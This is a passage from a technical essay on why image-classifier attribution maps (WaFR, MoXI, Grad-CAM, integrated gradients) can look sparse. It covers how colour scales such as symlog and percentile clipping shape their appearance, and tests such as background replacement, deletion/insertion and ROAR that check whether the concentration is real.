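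On 45 slides with tumours, WaFR ranked a random tumour patch above a random normal patch nearby about 95% of the time. Its highest-ranked patch was at least half tumour on 40 of the slides. It needed about 180 runs of the classifier per slide. Grad-CAM located the tumours even better, but it requires access to the network's internals.

Forty-one of the slides had several separate areas of tumour. On average, the top 5% of WaFR's tissue patches touched 52% of those areas, compared with 14% to 39% for the other removal methods. A pathologist who treated WaFR's top patches as a complete list would therefore still miss many areas of tumour. Redundancy may explain some of the omissions, and others may come from the 5% cutoff or from tumours that the classifier failed to recognise.

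The slide maps are also sparse by construction. When the search finds suitable patches, WaFR gives them at least 99% of the positive attribution and divides the rest among all the other tissue. That tissue therefore appears nearly black on the map, whether or not the classifier uses it.

### How interactions change the ranking

Redundancy is a kind of interaction, in which the joint effect of two regions differs from the sum of their separate effects. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, measure it as

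I(i, j) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

The interaction is negative when the regions carry overlapping information and positive when they are worth more together.

One example is a score that adds up the numbers in a set, counting repeated numbers only once. The set {2, 2, 1} has a score of 3. Each 2 adds 2 by itself, but the interaction between them is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, so the second one adds nothing. Ranking the numbers by their separate contributions would put both 2s ahead of the 1. All three numbers have a Shapley value of 1, so Shapley values don't show that a 2 and the 1 make a better pair than the two 2s.

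MoXI accounts for these interactions by adding one patch at a time. At each step, it tries every remaining patch and keeps the one that raises the network's confidence most. A second version starts with the full image and repeatedly takes out the patch whose removal lowers confidence most.

Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI on 1,000 photographs that a small vision transformer, ViT-T, classified correctly. With 4% of each image visible, about eight of its 196 patches, ViT-T classified 90% of the photographs correctly when MoXI selected the patches. With the same number of patches selected by estimated Shapley values, accuracy was 25%.

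MoXI should do well here because it ranks patches by revealing them, and the test also reveals patches in order. Still, the size of the gap shows how poorly the contributions of individual patches can predict their effect as a group.

In the examples, the version that adds patches selected background as well as the object, such as the sea around a duck, while the version that removes patches concentrated on the object. So a background patch can help the model predict the right class when only a few patches are visible, but be unnecessary when the whole object is visible.

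MoXI also stops building its heatmap at the first correct classification when adding patches, or at the first wrong one when removing them. The patches left dark include any that would repeat evidence already on the map. In the set {2, 2, 1}, the second 2 would come last, although it is identical to the first.

### Probabilities, logits and saturation

The choice of target score can produce near-zero attributions too. Suppose the log-odds of a class are the sum of the effects in the sixteen-region example, 7.65 in all. The network then gives the class a probability of 99.95%. Removing one region at a time has these effects:

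| Region | Loss of log-odds | Loss of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 6 | 0.161 |
| Second | 2 | 0.003 |
| Evidence against the class | −1 | −0.0003 |
| Each of the other thirteen | 0.05 | 0.00002 |

The strongest region's effect is three times the second region's in log-odds and 53 times in probability. Changing only the units from log-odds to probability raises the Gini index from 0.81 to 0.93, close to the maximum of 0.94 for sixteen regions. This increase is larger than the one from the lasso.

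Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, explain how this works for gradients. For a class with probability p, softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by

p(1 − p)

The gradient of a class's softmax probability p includes the gradient of that class's logit multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. The probability's gradient also includes terms for the other classes' logits. An attribution map computed from the probability can therefore be almost black for a confident prediction, even though the class's logit still responds to many regions.

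A region that raises every class's logit by 1 gets a logit attribution of 1, even though it has no effect on any class's probability. If we want to know why the network preferred one class to the others, zero is a reasonable attribution for that region. Log-odds also give it zero, and unlike probabilities, they don't flatten out when the network is confident.

The choice of output can also affect how a map scores on the test researchers use to judge it. On 224-pixel images, WaFR's dense term uses probabilities, and switching it to logits lowered the insertion score for ResNet-50 by 0.012. This small drop is unsurprising, since the insertion test measures probability.

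### Rectification and coarse grids in Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM replaces every negative value with zero, so a region with strong evidence against a class looks the same as one with no evidence. If the weighted feature maps sum to 6, 2, −1 and 0.05 at four positions, the heatmap shows 6, 2, 0 and 0.05.

Zeros can also appear before this step, because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients. Suppose the target score is a feature's total value in the left half of the image minus its total value in the right half. The gradient is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, so the average is 0 and the feature disappears from the heatmap, even though the score depends only on that feature.

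Grad-CAM's grid is also coarse. For a 224 × 224 image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7 positions, or one for every 32 × 32 pixels. A small object and its surroundings may share a position, and their opposing evidence can cancel. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image can't recover the lost detail, and it can spread a strong value into neighbouring areas, so a background can look too bright as well as too dark.

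### Area limits and ties

Methods that optimise a mask often limit how much of the image it can keep. If sixteen regions contribute equally and the limit is 25%, the mask keeps four and leaves the other twelve at zero. The map then has a Gini index of 0.75 for a model that uses every region equally. The 1.5% masks that SEAMS found for ViT-B/16 were sparse because SEAMS set that budget. The finding about the network was that it still gave the class a high probability from the part of the image that was kept.

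A penalty on the mask's area is less rigid than a fixed limit but has a similar effect. If regions contribute independently and the penalty for keeping each one is 0.1, the mask will drop every region that adds less than 0.1 to the score. Redundant regions also disappear, since a second copy incurs the same penalty as the first without raising the score.

When removing any of several pixels would have exactly the same effect, the rule for breaking the tie can decide where the remaining pixels appear. Carter and colleagues found a band of remaining pixels along the bottom edge for ResNet20, and suspected that their search often met such ties and broke them by a fixed rule. If the rule always removes the first tied pixel from the top, pixels near the bottom will remain longest.

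To check this, they added tiny random numbers to the network's outputs, large enough to break ties but too small to affect meaningful differences. They repeated the search three times on each of 1,000 images. The pixels moved away from the bottom edge and towards the centre, which supports their explanation.

Sparse maps are especially vulnerable to this problem because many of their regions tie at zero. In a test that removes pixels in order of attribution, the software still has to order the tied pixels somehow. Adding a dense term, as WaFR does, avoids most of these ties. When Danese and colleagues checked whether the highest-ranked pixel lay on the target, they broke ties at random. If they had counted a success whenever any of the tied pixels was on the target, a uniform map would have had a perfect score.

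### Background that looks too important

Estimation errors can also add attribution to regions that contribute little. Integrated gradients was meant to deal with saturation, where the score levels off, but the score may also be level along much of the method's path. In an example from Miglani and colleagues, the logit for "harvester" rose during the first third of the path and then stayed nearly constant.

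One study examined 2,500 ImageNet photographs and split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its total change. For Inception v3, this happened after 28% of the path on average. By completeness, the attributions from after the split add up to the remaining 10% of the change, yet their absolute values were, on average, about 2.5 times as large as those from before it.

Most of the later attributions must therefore have cancelled out. They appear as scattered positive and negative pixels on a detailed map, which can make an unimportant background look busy.

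Miglani and colleagues then compared the damage from removing the highest-ranked pixels with the damage from removing the lowest-ranked ones. A larger difference suggests a more faithful map. For Inception v3, the difference was 0.284 with attributions from the first part of the path, 0.157 with those from the saturated part and 0.249 with both. Leaving out the saturated part improved the map by this measure, but the test used the same zero baseline as the attributions, which may have favoured gradients near that baseline.

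A network can also respond strongly to small changes in a pixel it doesn't need. When Carter and colleagues ran their faster search on Inception v3, the search often removed the most salient pixels first, and the network stayed confident without them.

Background tokens can also make a vision transformer's attention map misleading. The map shows how strongly the network weights each image patch when it combines information. Danese and colleagues note that some background tokens have unusually high norms, meaning that the vectors representing them are large, and that these tokens distort attention maps. A map could therefore highlight a patch of plain sky that has little effect on the class score.

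In the experiment with ViT-T, attention was a poor guide to which patches were sufficient for correct classification. When Sumiyasu and colleagues kept the 4% of patches ranked highest by attention rollout, which combines attention across layers, the network classified only 4% of the images correctly. The experiment doesn't show whether high-norm tokens were responsible. Another possible cause is that attention rollout doesn't account for redundancy, so it may have chosen several patches with the same information.

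## How colour scales change the look of a sparse map

The same attributions can look sparse or busy depending on how software turns them into colours. This usually takes four steps:

1. Keep the sign of each attribution, take its absolute value, or replace negative values with zero.
2. Clip extreme values, so that anything beyond a chosen limit counts as equal to the limit.
3. Normalise the results to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1.
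4. Look up each normalised value in a colour map, which assigns a colour to every number in the range.

Dropping the sign of the attributions can make the maps of two very different networks look alike. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and found that the maps hardly changed. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that this was partly because the maps used absolute values. They compared integrated gradients for trained and randomised networks on 50 MNIST digits. With absolute values, the rank correlation between the maps was close to 1, largely because both maps had zeros at the same black pixels. The correlation fell to 0 when they kept the signs.

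Normalisation can also change the meaning of a dark region. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) gives the two usual formulas for class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM:

max: s = max(0, a) / a_max

min-max: s = (a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min)

In the sixteen-region example, the attributions are 6, 2, −1 and 0.05 for each of the thirteen background regions. Max normalisation gives each background region 0.8% of full colour and the negative region none. Min-max normalisation gives each background region 15%, but a region with no effect would get 14%, so nearly all of that colour comes from shifting the scale so that −1 maps to zero.

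*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that outliers can make everything on a normalised map look about equally important. Under min-max normalisation, a single very negative value can do this. If the −1 were −94, the background would get 94% of full colour, the second-strongest region 96% and the strongest 100%. A very large positive value instead leaves almost everything else blank.

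### When one large value sets the scale

Screens usually display 256 levels of brightness, from 0 to 255. On a linear scale, the strongest region in the example gets 255 and each background region gets 2, which looks black.

In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (2019), Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues found the same problem in real maps. They used integrated gradients with a black baseline to explain why a GoogLeNet classifier labelled a photograph "fireboat". On a linear scale, the map showed the water jets on the left, but not the jets on the right or the boat's structure. It looked much like a map of only the 500 strongest pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution magnitude.

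Across 63 images and three attribution methods, the strongest 15% or so of pixels, about 150,000 out of a million, held 80% of the attribution magnitude. Those maps really were concentrated, since that share implies a Gini index of at least 0.65. But a picture that shows only 500 pixels in a million makes the index look close to 1.

The invisible pixels may not all matter to the network. Part of their magnitude may come from positive and negative attributions that cancel, like those Miglani and colleagues found on the saturated part of the path. Making these pixels visible gives a more accurate picture of the attribution values, but not necessarily of what the network relies on.

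### Clipping by percentile

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues made more of the fireboat map visible by clipping it at the 99th percentile, which gave the top 1% of pixels the same colour and so made them indistinguishable. Among the strongest pixels that together covered 75% of the positive attribution, the weakest had only 1/25 of the maximum before clipping, a brightness of about 10 out of 255. After clipping, it had a fifth of the maximum, a brightness of about 50, which is visible against black.

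They also tried clipping on a retinal photograph that a network had correctly classified as showing severe diabetic eye disease. The linear map left out many of the small haemorrhages and swollen vessels. Clipping below the 30th percentile and above the 95th showed more of these signs, and two ophthalmologists preferred that version. This is a single image, and the doctors' preference doesn't show that the network used those signs. But the attributions were already in the data, and the linear scale had made them hard to see.

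Clipping low values can make a map look sparser than it is. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) set every value below the 80th percentile to that percentile and every value above the 99th to the 99th, then normalised the values to between 0 and 1. This gives about 80% of the pixels the darkest colour, regardless of what the network computes.

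Suppose a map has 100 regions with attributions of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and so on up to 1.99. It is nearly flat, with a Gini index of 0.11. If the colour scale starts at 1.79, so that any value at or below 1.79 is displayed as zero, 80 of the regions are completely dark and the Gini index of the displayed values is 0.86.

*SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule in a figure that compares four methods on a retinal image from a premature baby. The figure shows only each method's top 5% of pixels and colours the rest purple. Readers can compare where the highest-ranked pixels lie and whether they form continuous vessels, but they can't tell which method gives the most concentrated attributions, because the rule fixes the share of visible pixels in advance.

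Some software also cleans up the shapes on a map. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues describe opening, which removes small isolated spots, and closing, which fills small holes. They suggest keeping these as a separate setting because a network may rely on a texture that looks like noise. Opening could erase patterns like the scattered pixels in Carter and colleagues' sufficient subsets.

### One scale per image or one for all

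With max normalisation, every map with any positive attribution contains at least one region in full colour. If a second image's sixteen attributions were each a hundredth of those in the example, the two maps would look identical when each had its own scale. On a shared scale, the second map's strongest region would get only 1% of full colour, and the map would be almost blank.

Scaling each attribution map separately can make bananas look less important than they are when they fill an image, and can magnify faint banana-like details in an image without any. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which gives this example, proposes normalising with attributions from a large set of natural images instead.

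In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) used a shared colour scale for their maps of a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to curves. The maps for plain patches of colour were blank, correctly showing that nothing in those patches excited or inhibited the unit. Red marked excitation, blue marked inhibition and green marked places with both, so opposing contributions stayed visible instead of cancelling.

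Separate scaling also affected Sundararajan and Taly's own figures. They kept the signs but stretched each map to the full range from 0 to 255. As they randomised the network, the sum of the attributions approached zero, but the colours stayed just as strong. They acknowledged this and printed the sum below each map, an easy fix when separate scales are needed.

*Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) splits an anomaly score into components and draws a heatmap of each. Separate colour limits make each component's details easier to see, while a shared limit makes the components' sizes comparable. In both cases, the limit is the 99th percentile over all the images in the training or test set, so one unusual image has little influence on it.

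### A logarithmic scale that keeps the sign

A symmetric logarithmic scale, or symlog, compresses large values without making them equal. It replaces each attribution a with

s(a) = sign(a) · log₁₀(1 + |a|/c)

Symlog converts each attribution a to a scaled value s, keeping its sign and compressing its magnitude. The threshold c sets where the compression begins. Well below c, the scale is almost linear, so doubling a nearly doubles s. Well above c, multiplying a by ten adds about 1 to the magnitude of s. Dividing s by its largest magnitude on the map gives the share of full colour.

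With c = 0.05, a background region in the example has s = log₁₀(2) = 0.30, and the strongest region has s = log₁₀(121) = 2.08. The background therefore gets 14% of full colour. The table compares other settings, with minus signs for the colour that represents evidence against the class:

| Attribution | Linear | Linear, clipped at 2 | Symlog, c = 1 | Symlog, c = 0.05 | Symlog, c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
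| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 100% | 56% | 77% | 87% |
| −1 | −17% | −50% | −36% | −63% | −79% |
| 0.05 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 14% | 45% |

Clipping at 2 and symlog with c = 1 make the background equally visible, but only symlog keeps the two strongest regions distinct. Lowering c to 0.001 gives the background nearly half of full colour, although the attributions and their Gini index of 0.81 haven't changed. Calculating the index from the colour values in the last column would give 0.13, so concentration measures should always use the original attributions.

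Plotting libraries often use a piecewise version instead of this formula. In Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, the scale is linear between −linthresh and linthresh and logarithmic outside that range. The linscale setting controls how much of the colour range the linear part takes up. By default, each half takes up as much as one tenfold increase on the logarithmic part, according to an older Matplotlib guide in Debian's archive. With linthresh at 0.05, a background region gets about a third of full colour, compared with 14% when c = 0.05. The two thresholds aren't interchangeable, so a caption should state which version the map uses.

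*On the accretion history of galaxy clusters* (Vallés-Pérez, Planelles and Quilis, 2020) uses another piecewise version to map gas flowing into and out of galaxy clusters. It sets the threshold as a fraction of the largest value, about 1/3,200 in its plots. The same settings would give our background regions 47% of full colour.

### Evidence from other kinds of display

No published studies seem to test symlog on image attribution maps. The argument for it rests on the formula and on research into displaying large value ranges.

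*Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection* (2022) is a close precedent. It used an ordinary logarithmic colour scale for maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a network's output backwards through its layers. The stated purpose was to reduce noise, which is surprising because a logarithmic scale usually makes small values brighter. The effect probably depended on the scale's lower limit. The study's Grad-CAM and LIME maps used linear scales capped at the 95th percentile, so the darkness of their backgrounds can't be compared with that of the logarithmic maps.

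Matplotlib's documentation illustrates symlog with a surface that has a tall positive hump and a much smaller negative one. The negative hump is almost invisible on a linear scale, but symlog shows its shape clearly. Symlog could likewise make a region with modest evidence against a class easier to see in an attribution map.

*Lost in Magnitudes* (Batziakoudi, Rey et al., 2025) reviews research on displaying values that span at least four orders of magnitude. Linear charts can shrink the smaller values to less than a pixel. Logarithmic charts keep them visible and help people find the highest and lowest values, but people often misread the scale as linear and struggle to judge differences or ratios. On a symlog map with c = 0.05, for instance, someone might think the second region contributes 77% as much as the strongest, when it contributes a third as much.

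Some designs avoid this by showing a number's order of magnitude separately from its leading digits. One colour scheme in the review uses hue for the order of magnitude and intensity for the digits. Batziakoudi and colleagues tested two new designs of this kind in a crowdsourced experiment and found that the designs helped people make quantitative comparisons. The experiment used charts, so its results may not carry over to heatmaps, where a change of hue could look like a boundary in the image.

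### Setting the threshold from the noise

Symlog can magnify sampling errors as well as real contributions. In the earlier estimate with 1,000 masks, the standard error of each region's effect was about 0.13. If a region had no effect but its estimate was off by that amount, it would get 2% of full colour on a linear scale and 56% on a symlog scale with c = 0.001. The background would fill with patches of both colours, even though we couldn't tell from the estimates whether any of those regions mattered.

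It therefore makes sense to measure the noise before choosing c. If a method samples masks, one can run it with several random seeds and compute the standard deviation of each region's attribution. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline gives the same map each time, but using more steps along the path shows how far its values are from converging.

I would start with c at about three times the typical error. Here c would be 0.4, so an error of 0.13 would get 10% of full colour and the region with a value of −1 would get 45%. The true background effects of 0.05, which are too small to measure with 1,000 masks, would get 4%.

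With 25,600 masks, the standard error falls to 0.025 and c to 0.075. The background regions get about 12% of full colour, and most of them should have the same sign. Independent errors around zero would produce a roughly even mix of positive and negative regions, so a background mostly in one colour suggests that the small contributions are real. A linear colour scale would leave these signs practically invisible.

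If the background stays blank on this scale, it probably has no contributions as large as 0.25 for the chosen method and baseline, since a contribution of that size, ten times the standard error, would get 33% of full colour. The background's total contribution could still be large, because many regions can each contribute too little to see. A lasso may also have set some effects to zero, and these stay blank because symlog leaves zero at zero.

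### What to print beside the map

A colour bar should show the original attribution values and their units, with enough tick marks to make the logarithmic spacing obvious. On a signed map, the limits should be equally far from zero so that zero gets the neutral colour. The caption should give c, any clipping, and whether the limits apply to one image or to all of them. Maps that readers will compare need the same limits and c.

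A cumulative plot avoids the colour scale. It sorts the regions by absolute attribution and shows the share of the total in the top region, the top two, the top three and so on. In the sixteen-region example, the line rises to 62%, 83% and 93%, then climbs slowly to 100% over the thirteen background regions. For the fireboat, the same plot would show that the 500 strongest pixels held only 7.7% of the total.

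Noise affects this plot too, because positive and negative errors can't cancel once absolute values are taken. With a standard error of 0.13, thirteen regions with no effect at all would add about 1.35 to the absolute total on average, about twice the real background contribution of 0.65. A second plot of the sorted, signed attributions, with lines marking the noise level above and below zero, makes it easier to see how much of the tail could be error.

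## Tests that separate real concentration from an artifact

Even when a colour scale shows the attributions accurately, their concentration may not come from the model. To find out whether it does, we have to run the model again on altered images, with other settings or weights, or on tasks where we already know which regions matter. Seven tests do this, and each can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to whether the model depends on only a few parts of the image.

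### Replacing everything that scored low

If a model uses only a few regions, we should be able to change all the others at once without changing the target score much. The most direct test does exactly that:

1. Before running anything, choose the set S of regions to keep, such as the top 10%, and a margin δ, the largest change in score that counts as small.
2. Pick a photograph of another class at random and copy its content into every region outside S.
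3. Record the drop in the target score, D = f(x) − f(altered image).
4. Repeat with many photographs. Each time, also replace only a random half of the low-scoring regions.

If the model's dependence is sparse, D should stay between −δ and δ for nearly every photograph. If the background was dark only because of the baseline or a penalty, many replacements should push D outside that range. The random halves in step 4 guard against effects that cancel each other. If one background region contributes 2 to the score and another contributes −2, replacing both may leave the score unchanged even though the model uses each of them.

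The margin should depend on the conclusion being tested. In the sixteen-region example, the thirteen background regions contribute 0.65 in total, so removing them would fail the test with a margin of 0.5 but pass with a margin of 1. If the question is why the model scored one class above another, the margin should be well below the gap between their logits.

A non-significant change doesn't show that the background has no effect. Suppose sixteen replacements lower the log-odds by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The 95% confidence interval for the average drop runs from −0.34 to 0.94. It includes zero, but also a drop of 0.94, which would cut the odds of the class by 61%. With 400 replacements and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.18 to 0.42. The change would then be significant, but the whole interval would be within a margin of 0.5.

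The average can also be small when the changes for individual photographs are large. If the drops in this example follow a normal distribution, only 31% of them are within 0.5 of zero. A better measure is the share of replacements that stay inside the margin. If all 60 photographs in a random sample stay inside it, we can be about 95% confident that at least 95% of such photographs would too.

A failure is harder to interpret, because the altered image may confuse the network. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained a lot of information that the original network couldn't use in that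 form.

Replacing the background with real photographs avoids flat patches of colour but adds seams and new objects. If the new background contains a cat, a good classifier should detect it, and the log-odds for "dog" should fall even if the classifier ignored the original background. The logit of the target class is therefore a better main score, with the log-odds reported beside it. Repeating the test with photographs of the same class also helps. Their seams are just as unnatural, so if the score holds with these photographs but falls with the others, the content of the background probably matters.

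Even if the map passes the test, regions outside S may also suffice. To check, we can replace S and keep everything else. If the score holds again, the evidence is redundant and the map shows only part of it.

### Repeating the map with other settings

Combining three baselines, three penalties, two region sizes and five random seeds gives 90 versions of a map. For each, we can record the Gini index and which regions are in the top 10%. Both should stay roughly the same if the model depends on only a few regions, but if the concentration is an artifact, they should change with the setting that causes it.

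The lasso shows how this looks. In the sixteen-region example, raising the penalty has this effect:

| Penalty | Nonzero regions | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 |

The number of nonzero regions depends almost entirely on the penalty, so it is weak evidence about the model. The strongest region is more trustworthy because it stays the same as the penalty changes.

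Before we compare maps with different region sizes, we need to put them on a common grid. With integrated gradients, we can do this by summing the pixel attributions inside each patch. With occlusion or Shapley values, the fine and coarse maps may differ even after summing, because removing a whole patch can have a different effect from removing its pieces separately.

Comparing maps made with different random seeds shows how much variation to expect from noise alone. With 127 masks and no wavelets, WaFR's maps of the same image had an average rank correlation of only 0.44 between seeds. If maps made with two different baselines had a correlation of 0.4 under those conditions, we couldn't attribute the difference to the baselines.

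Agreement between settings is convincing only if the settings differ in a way that could expose an artifact. Black, dark grey and dark blue baselines will all make a dark lesion look unimportant, so at least one baseline should be much brighter than the low-scoring regions. Occlusion will miss redundant evidence whichever of these colours it uses. Settings can also disagree without any of them being wrong, because comparisons with different baselines can have different correct answers.

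### Comparing sparse and dense surrogates

A linear surrogate predicts the target score from the regions a mask keeps, so we can test it on masks not used to fit it. We fit one surrogate with a lasso and another with either no penalty or a ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. If only a few regions matter, the sparse surrogate should predict the scores on these held-out masks about as well as the dense one. If the lasso removed many small but real contributions, the dense surrogate should predict better, provided there are enough masks to estimate those contributions.

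The choice of test masks matters a great deal. In the version of the example with 196 regions, 193 faint background regions provide 9.65 of the net score of 16.65. If each mask hides a random half of the regions, roughly half of the background is visible every time, so the background accounts for only 1.2% of the variation in the scores. A surrogate that ignored the background entirely would therefore look almost perfect on these masks.

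The difference appears when a mask hides the whole background. The sparse surrogate's constant includes half of the background's contribution, because on average half of the background was visible in training, so its prediction would be too high by about 4.8. The test set should therefore include masks that hide or show all the low-scoring regions together.

A dense surrogate can estimate the total background effect even when it can't estimate the effect of any one region. Suppose the part of the output that a linear model misses has a standard deviation of 2. With 1,000 masks, each background effect of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.14, which is too large to estimate that effect reliably. But the errors partly cancel when all 193 effects are added, so their total of 9.65 has a standard error of only about 2.

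Similar accuracy from the two surrogates isn't evidence of sparse dependence if both predict poorly. Suppose an image has eight identical regions, and any one of them is enough for the full score. If each region is hidden independently with probability one half, the best linear surrogate explains only 3% of the variation in the score. Both surrogates would predict poorly because the regions interact.

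There is little published evidence for this comparison. The closest result is that WaFR's insertion score drops without its dense term, but that experiment tested finished maps rather than predictions on new masks.

Good predictions also don't guarantee that a surrogate divides the credit correctly. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, tested this on synthetic data with the formula

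y = |x₁| + x₂³ + exp(x₃) + sin(2x₄) + 0 · x₅

plus a little noise. Their method, NObSP, splits a network's output into a separate function for each input. They compared it with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a linear surrogate. KernelSHAP's attributions added up exactly to the network's output, as its design requires, while NObSP's left 2.5% of the variation unexplained. Yet NObSP matched the true functions better, with a score of 0.989 out of 1 against 0.966.

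### Deleting and inserting in order

Deletion and insertion, which earlier sections used to compare maps, have simple formulas. For N pixels,

deletion = (1/N) Σₖ f(image with the top k pixels replaced)

insertion = (1/N) Σₖ f(baseline with the top k pixels restored)

Here f is usually the probability of the target class, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Schinagl and colleagues point out that deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the pixels. The scores can therefore show that a map ranks regions well, but not that its degree of concentration is right. Suppose one map gives sixteen regions the attributions 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 16, and another gives them 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32,768, in the same order. Their Gini indices are 0.31 and 0.81, but their deletion and insertion scores are identical.

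The full curves contain more information than their averages. If the model depends on only a few regions, insertion should reach almost the full score after those regions are added and then level off. Removing the lowest-ranked regions first should leave the score nearly unchanged until only a few remain. If a few regions are bright only because of the method, both curves should look more like those for a random order.

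Zhang shows why the random order is essential. The pruning study used 2,000 ImageNet images and replaced deleted pixels with zeros. The table gives the average scores for each map and for random orders, along with the network's average confidence on intact images:

| Network | Confidence | Deletion, map | Insertion, map | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.216 | 0.599 | 0.394 |
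| Extra training, no pruning | 0.889 | 0.210 | 0.708 | 0.385 |
| 70% pruned | 0.857 | 0.180 | 0.662 | 0.317 |
| 90% pruned | 0.591 | 0.084 | 0.354 | 0.093 |

The deletion and insertion scores for the random order agree to within about 0.001, so one column is enough. In both cases the network receives a random selection of the pixels.

The most heavily pruned network has the lowest deletion score mainly because it is fragile, and its map beats a random order by just 0.01. This advantage is small partly because a random order already scores 0.093, so no map can beat it by more than 0.093. On insertion, the same map beats a random order by 0.26, compared with 0.20 for the original network. The map therefore still identifies useful pixels, though the deletion test barely shows it. We need both tests, and we need to check how much room the random order leaves for improvement.

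A good score is also weaker evidence if the method optimises the map for that score. Schinagl and colleagues trained their explainer on smooth versions of the deletion and insertion scores. They varied the size of the regions during training, partly to keep the explainer from exploiting pixel-level shortcuts. A method like this needs a different test, such as replacing the background with real photographs.

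### The sparsest maps did worst on average

Caicedo and colleagues also directly compared concentration with deletion. They tested four methods that, like Grad-CAM, combine the feature maps inside a convolutional network. One of them, Eigen-CAM, weights the feature maps by their first principal component, the pattern that accounts for most of their variation.

Their version of deletion masks the highest-ranked patches with zeros and averages the drop in the class probability. Higher is therefore better, the reverse of the usual deletion score. The table averages both measures over the nine combinations of network and dataset for which they report both:

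| Method | Sparseness | Region deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 0.69 | 0.582 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.45 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 | 0.603 |
| NObSP-CAM | 0.43 | 0.600 |

Eigen-CAM had the sparsest maps in all nine combinations and the lowest average deletion score. It had the lowest score in ten of the full set of twelve combinations. One exception was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where it had the best score, 0.647, ahead of Grad-CAM's 0.629.

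This is good evidence that a sparser map isn't necessarily more faithful, but it doesn't show that sparsity made Eigen-CAM worse. The deletion test ranks the patches, so Eigen-CAM scored lower because it often put them in a worse order. One likely reason is that it doesn't use the target class, so it produces the same map for "dog" and "cat", concentrated wherever the network's features are strongest. The deletion scores also differ only modestly, and they all come from a single baseline.

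### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to stop unfamiliar images from distorting deletion scores. They computed an attribution map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the removed pixels were informative, the new networks should be less accurate.

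Several popular methods did poorly. Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation (which passes only positive gradients backwards) lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels, on all three datasets and at every level of removal from 10% to 90%. Squaring the attributions made these methods slightly better than random, perhaps because strong evidence against a class then also counts as important. Averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of the image did far better.

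*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10. With DeepSHAP, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the images, so these results don't show that the original networks ignored the removed pixels. Those networks may have ignored much of the information that remains. For example, a model can depend on a dog's face alone, while a new network trained on images without faces learns to recognise the paws. Accuracy would then fall only slightly, even though the original model's map was correct.

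Hooker and colleagues' own artificial data illustrate the difference. Each example had sixteen inputs, only four of them related to the label:

x = a · z/10 + d · η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0

Only the first four numbers in a are nonzero, so the other twelve inputs are unrelated to the label. The noise η affects all sixteen inputs, and ε is a small extra noise. When the twelve unrelated inputs were removed first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until removal reached the other four.

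"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" treats the quick fall in accuracy without retraining as a false alarm, but the formula for its synthetic data suggests that the model really did depend on the removed inputs. In the four informative inputs, the noise from η is typically about ten times as large as the signal. A linear model can use the other twelve inputs to estimate that noise and subtract it. A model that does this depends on all sixteen inputs, even though the twelve contain no information about the label on their own. Once the twelve are removed, a retrained model can do the same subtraction with the remaining four.

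ROAR is therefore a poor test of sparse dependence. Hooker and colleagues mention a related limitation for models that explicitly select features, such as those with an ℓ1 penalty. A retrained model could start using inputs that the original ignored, so they recommend masking those inputs before retraining.

### Information in the shape of the mask

The shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a network must determine whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, but if the marked pixels are blacked out, a retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the black patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the test wrongly gives the map a bad score.

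They separate the two sources of information with an identity. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. The altered image's information about the class equals the information from the visible pixels once the mask is known, plus the information from the mask alone, minus a correction. The correction is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known.

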